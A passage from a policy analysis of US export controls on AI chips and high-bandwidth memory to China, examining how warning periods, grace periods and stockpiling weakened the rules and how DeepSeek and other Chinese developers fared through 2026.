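| October 2023: A800 and H800 | At least 3½ months | 30 days, cut to 6 | About $3 billion | $0.2–0.9 billion |
| December 2024: HBM | About 4 months | 29 days | 4–6 million stacks | 2.3–4 million stacks |
| April 2025: H20 | At least 6 weeks | None | About $2.8 billion | None |

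No company has published its shipments for exactly these periods, so the last two columns are estimates. The dollar figures are Nvidia's average daily sales to China multiplied by the number of days, and the 2023 figures include networking equipment. The upper figure for the 2023 grace period also includes the largest early deliveries consistent with Nvidia's results. The memory figures are based on the seven million stacks that Samsung probably supplied in the last quarter of 2024. They assume that 2.3 to 4 million of those were delivered in December, and include about a million more for August and September.

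The start of each warning period is also uncertain. In the table, the HBM warning period starts with the Reuters report of late July 2024, but Grunewald and Akula count nine months of warning. The H20 period starts in late February 2025, when Reuters reported that the US government was considering restrictions, although some buyers say they had been preparing since 2024.

### Leaks or grace periods

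More goods arrived before each announcement than after it, but companies would have bought many of them anyway. A better test is how much the government would have stopped by acting sooner.

An immediate BIS ban on HBM at the start of August 2024 would have stopped about 8 million stacks from Samsung. An immediate ban on December 2 would have stopped only 2.3 to 4 million. The four-month wait therefore let through 4 to 5.7 million stacks, at least as many as the grace period did.

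The grace period still weakened the rules considerably. If Huawei got 80 percent of December's high-bandwidth memory stacks and used ten for each working Ascend 910C, those stacks were enough for 184,000 to 320,000 chips, or three and a half to six months of production at Huawei's 2025 pace. Epoch AI estimates that the whole stockpile left at the start of 2026 was enough for 280,000 chips.

The grace period mattered so much partly because the long warning had given Samsung time to stock memory or start producing it. Patel and colleagues also blame the government and the media for making the restrictions public many months ahead. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* compares the result to a government debating a surprise attack and compromising on "attacking without the surprise".

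Even without a long warning, a grace period for the H20 would have let Nvidia ship many more chips, because it was about to speed up deliveries. At its planned pace, it would have shipped about $3.5 billion of H20s, or roughly 290,000 chips, in the 30 days from April 9. That is three-quarters of what it shipped in the ten weeks before the ban. In 2023, when Nvidia was short of chips, it would have shipped only $0.8 billion to $1 billion worth in the 24 or 25 days that the government cut from the grace period.

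The longest delay came after the government had found the gap in its rule, and it had little to do with leaks or grace periods. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the Commerce Department realized within a month of the October 2022 rule that it did not cover the H800. Former officials told CSIS that the problem was clear inside the government by December 2022. On either account, the government took at least another ten months to close the gap.

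Officials had expected Nvidia to take several years to develop a new chip for China. They didn't know that Nvidia could modify chips it had already made. Its chips contain tiny electrical fuses that let the company switch off defective parts after manufacture, and Nvidia blew some of these fuses to turn A100s into A800s with slower links. The H800 needed minor redesign.

CSIS counts more than $9 billion of Nvidia sales to China in the year to October 2023, including products with little connection to AI. The August 2022 letter to Nvidia came as a surprise, but the lack of warning achieved little because the limits still allowed the sale of a good substitute.

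### Why the government gives notice

A rule on chipmaking tools works poorly if Japanese and Dutch companies keep selling them to China. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said in December 2024 that she had to make sure China couldn't buy the same goods from Japan, Korea or Europe, according to CSIS. Her department therefore had to discuss its plans with other governments, and each discussion increased the number of people who could leak them.

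Hawkins reported that the December 2024 rule followed months of deliberation, talks with Japan and the Netherlands, and heavy lobbying by American chip-equipment makers. The details changed several times. When news of a milder draft emerged, shares in the Japanese equipment maker Kokusai Electric rose 23 percent, so early information about the rule was valuable to investors as well as to Chinese buyers.

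Contracts and shipments already under way are another reason for delay. Morgan Lewis' *Commerce Significantly Expands Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2024) says exceptions in the December rule gave companies some time to adjust. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) notes the rule also had savings clauses, which typically let goods already in transit reach their destination.

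The Bureau of Industry and Security doesn't have to consult the public before an export rule like those on chips takes effect. It issued the 2022, 2023 and 2024 rules as interim final rules, which can bind companies before the public comments on them. It accepted comments on the December 2024 rule for two months after that rule took effect, while it was still reviewing comments on the two rules from October 2023. Companies had long warnings because of diplomacy, lobbying and slow decisions inside the government, so a faster legal procedure alone wouldn't remove them.

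### How BIS can bind one company at once

BIS can also send a single company a letter saying that it needs a license for certain products. The requirement applies to that company immediately, even if its competitors have until a later date.

The August 2022 notices, the October 2023 order to Nvidia and the H20 requirement all took effect immediately for the companies that received them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* reported that the October 2023 order covered any Nvidia data-center product with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. For other companies, the published effective date was still November 17.

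Restricting sales by letter works well for AI chips because one letter to Nvidia can stop most legal sales. CSIS cites an estimate that Nvidia has 90 percent of the world market. Letters would work less well for chipmaking tools, because BIS would have to reach several large companies, two of them foreign.

A letter probably wouldn't have stopped Samsung's memory sales in 2024 either. The US couldn't restrict memory made in South Korea until BIS added HBM to its control list, which required a rule. BIS could have made that rule binding on the day it was published.

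It came close to doing so in November 2026, when it restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in data centers abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that BIS filed the rule on November 16 and that it took effect on November 19. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) says the rule takes effect in 90 days. Both could be right if companies have longer to comply with some parts, as they did in December 2024.

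Morrison Foerster describes some of the rule's changes as widely anticipated and others as unexpected. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites a Reuters report of November 12 that Chinese companies were already scrambling for computing capacity abroad. But a company can't stockpile rented computing. It can sign a longer lease or train a model earlier than planned, but the lease is useless once the data center has to stop serving it. Advance notice is therefore much less useful to a company that rents chips than to one that buys them.

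Suppliers reacted quickly. Kok and colleagues report that at least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia, and that bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data center meant to serve ByteDance.

### The case for immediate effect

CSIS makes the fullest argument for issuing controls quickly. The United States and its allies update their controls about once a year, while Chinese companies can place large orders within weeks of a leak. Delay protects American sellers and their Chinese customers from sudden losses, but it also lets Chinese companies stock up on foreign parts and machines to use while they develop their own, which leaves fewer chips and tools for buyers elsewhere. CSIS prefers simple rules, issued quickly and updated often, to a carefully designed rule that arrives too late.

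SMIC stockpiled lithography machines but reportedly lacked other tools it needed to use them fully. In its paper on DeepSeek, CSIS reports that SMIC bought the Dutch machines because it expected the Netherlands to restrict them. By December 2024, industry sources said, it had enough for 85,000 wafers a month across its 14-nanometer and more advanced lines. Yet it was making only about 20,000 7-nanometer wafers a month. The sources blamed a shortage of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement.

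The Dutch government announced its rule months ahead, whereas the American restrictions on tools in October 2022 took effect at once. SMIC had plenty of the Dutch machines, which it had time to buy, but too few of the American ones. The comparison isn't perfect, because SMIC also got American tools through shell companies and its yields were poor. Still, it suggests a government doesn't have to surprise buyers with every rule, because a shortage of one kind of tool can make a stockpile of another much less useful.

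#### Allies may not join

If the United States acts without its allies, Chinese factories can buy from Japanese and Dutch toolmakers instead, as they did after 2022. This is a strong reason to wait for allies before restricting tools, but a weak reason to wait before restricting AI chips, because no ally had a good substitute for the H800 or the H20.

Waiting for allies to act also achieved little in 2024. According to Hawkins, American officials threatened that summer to restrict foreign companies' sales directly, hoping that Japan and the Netherlands would impose their own restrictions. Both governments considered this an overreach and showed little interest in matching the new rules before Donald Trump took office. The United States then exempted both countries. The Netherlands restricted more measuring and inspection tools four months later, so the talks may have achieved something, but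 Chinese companies kept buying throughout.

#### Sellers may be left with goods they can't sell

NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge because of the sudden H20 ban. The charge lowered its adjusted gross margin for the quarter from 71.3 to 61.0 percent and its adjusted profit by about $3.7 billion, or 16 percent.

A one-month grace period would have let Nvidia ship only about a third of the $10.5 billion in sales that it lost through July. The sudden cutoff in October 2023 cost Nvidia much less, because other customers wanted the same chips. The cost to the seller depends mostly on whether it has made something that only China will buy. A company that knows rules can change overnight has a good reason to hold less of that stock.

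#### Buyers may hoard all the time

If Chinese companies never know when a rule is coming, they may keep a reserve permanently. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips a month at $12,000 each and wants a six-month reserve. The reserve would cost $72 million to buy. If each year borrowing costs 10 percent and the chips lose 25 percent of their value, holding the reserve costs about $25 million a year, or 17.5 percent of what the company spends on chips in a year. A company that knows the date of a ban can buy the same reserve in the last few weeks and avoid most of that cost.

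Stockpiling expensive chips for long therefore makes little sense unless the company can use them right away. Older memory is much cheaper to stockpile. In 2024, a stack cost around $160, so the ten needed for a working 910C cost about $1,600, or about an eighth of the chip's price at the start of 2026. The objection is more convincing for parts this cheap.

But Chinese companies already hoard without knowing when new rules will arrive. CXMT stockpiled tools in 2024 because it expected a US blacklisting that never came, and the large internet companies reportedly began preparing for an H20 ban long before it happened. Announcing rules in advance hasn't stopped the hoarding, so the government would probably gain more from acting quickly than it would lose from any extra stockpiling.

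### DeepSeek's V3 model and the H800

When a stockpile delays a rule's effect, it is hard to tell whether the rule has failed or has not had time to work. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, started the best-known argument over this question.

DeepSeek says it trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which were legal to buy until October 2023. According to CSIS, the final training run took 2,788,000 chip-hours, or about 57 days on that many chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the run cost $5.6 million, excluding earlier experiments, later training and the cost of running the finished model.

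The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* could not independently confirm the number of chips, but it found no technical evidence that DeepSeek had evaded the controls. It calculated that DeepSeek's methods would give the reported efficiency on those chips, and many of the methods are designed to cope with the H800's slow links between chips.

DeepSeek had many more chips than it used for this run. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had bought more than 10,000 A100s by mid-2022, before any US restriction on them. SemiAnalysis, cited by CSIS, estimated that the two companies also had 10,000 H800s, 10,000 H100s and 30,000 H20s. The H100s would have been illegal to export to China. In *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, Heim and Huang mention a reported cluster of 50,000 H800s instead, so the mix is uncertain. They argue that DeepSeek probably needed a large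 stock of chips to discover how to train a model with so few.

RAND says that a faster rule would have hurt DeepSeek by forcing it to use H20s, since the H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing power. At that ratio, training V3 in the same 57 days would have required about 13,700 H20s. Those would have cost roughly $165 million, compared with about $51 million for the H800s at $25,000 each. If SemiAnalysis is right that DeepSeek had 30,000 H20s, it could have trained V3 anyway, so a faster rule would have made the model more expensive and probably later but might not have prevented it.

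### Two readings of V3

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* cited V3 and its successor R1 as evidence against the policy because DeepSeek had built excellent models with a fraction of the computing power that leading American developers used. The legal scholar Angela Zhang, quoted by CSIS, went further and argued that the restrictions had pushed Chinese developers to become more efficient.

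If this is right, Chinese developers should have kept up in 2025 and 2026 by using their chips better. They should also have had little reason to complain about a shortage.

Heim and Huang argued in January 2025 that the controls had not had time to work, because serious restrictions on chips had started only in October 2023 and Chinese companies were still using data centers they had built before then. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* made the same point about timing. Ball's *What DeepSeek r1 Means* (2025) also denied that R1 had invalidated the controls.

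Heim and Huang expected Chinese companies to struggle when their data centers needed upgrading, especially if new models required 100,000 chips for training. Even without such large training runs, they expected companies to have trouble serving many users. AI companies typically spend 60 to 80 percent of their computing on running finished models.

A company with 100 chips might use 70 to serve its users and 30 for training. If usage rises by 40 percent and nothing becomes more efficient, serving takes 98 chips and leaves two for training. If usage rises by the same amount but the company halves the computing each request needs, serving takes 49 chips and leaves 51. Efficiency gains can therefore hide a shortage until usage catches up.

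CSIS adds that V3's low cost was not extraordinary. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that better algorithms and designs triple the performance achievable with the same computing power each year. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on an estimated 24,000 A100s. At Epoch AI's rate, training an equally good model two years later would take about 840 H100s, if the training took equally long. V3 used the equivalent of 2,048 H100s, though it was also a better model than GPT-4.

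DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese companies needed two to four times the computing power to get the same results, and CSIS attributes this to having H800s instead of H100s. But in the fuller quotation that Heim and Huang give, half of the fourfold gap comes from less efficient use of data, which is a matter of methods rather than chips. This popular piece of evidence for the effect of the controls is therefore weaker than it looks. Still, Liang said in July 2024 that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" holding his company back.

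### What happened in 2025 and 2026

The first signs of strain appeared within weeks of R1's release, when DeepSeek had outages and stopped accepting new users. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thought it far more likely that the company didn't have enough computing power for its new users.

DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 and V3 seven months later, but it didn't preview V4 until April 2026, sixteen months after V3. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed the next model's training. If so, the controls may have contributed to the delay by making Nvidia chips scarce, though the Chinese government was also pressing companies to use domestic chips.

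When DeepSeek previewed V4, it said the larger version, Pro, could cost up to 12 times as much as the smaller one, Flash, because of "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*. Huawei said its chips were used for part of Flash's training. The South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected limited capacity until the second half of the year, when more of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips would be available.

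The new chips didn't end the shortage. In November 2026, DeepSeek reportedly began cutting off long conversations and limiting daily use for people who don't pay (Lim, 2026, *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified*). An analyst cited by Kok and colleagues said buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips. Heim and Huang had predicted something similar for companies with many users.

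Chinese models did much better than that prediction might suggest. In early 2025, CSIS considered DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American models of mid-2024, a gap of roughly half a year. In November 2026, Ahmed warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. If nine months is the pessimistic forecast, the gap can't have grown much in almost two years. But American companies keep some of their best models private, so the true gap may be larger.

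Chinese developers also kept finding ways to use less computing. Fortune (2026) argued that they had learned to make their models efficient because computing was scarce, which let them charge much lower prices. In November, one of these developers, Z.AI, released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters. Z.AI says it performs as well as models with two to three trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

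Critics of the controls were mostly right about the quality of individual models, and defenders were mostly right about the shortage. But the chip bans did not cleanly test either side's forecast, because Chinese companies could still buy H20s until April 2025, use smuggled chips and rent capacity abroad. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centers supplied about 30 percent of Chinese companies' AI computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had expected that overseas capacity to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

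The November 2026 rule threatens that supply, and companies have been unusually frank about it. Tencent's Martin Lau was confident about the company's stock of chips in 2023, but he has now said that less access to computing could delay a future generation of its Hunyuan model. "It sets everyone back in China," he told analysts. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data center plans.

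People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot AI, a start-up with much less hardware of its own, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.AI missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship, and one person said the new rule could push the release into 2027.

The same person said that GLM-5.5 was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese releases slow down in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the loss of rented chips and how much to the loss of those answers. Moonshot's forecast offers a fairly specific test. If the company loses its overseas computing and still releases a major model every six months, defenders of the controls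 will have to explain why the shortage made so little difference.
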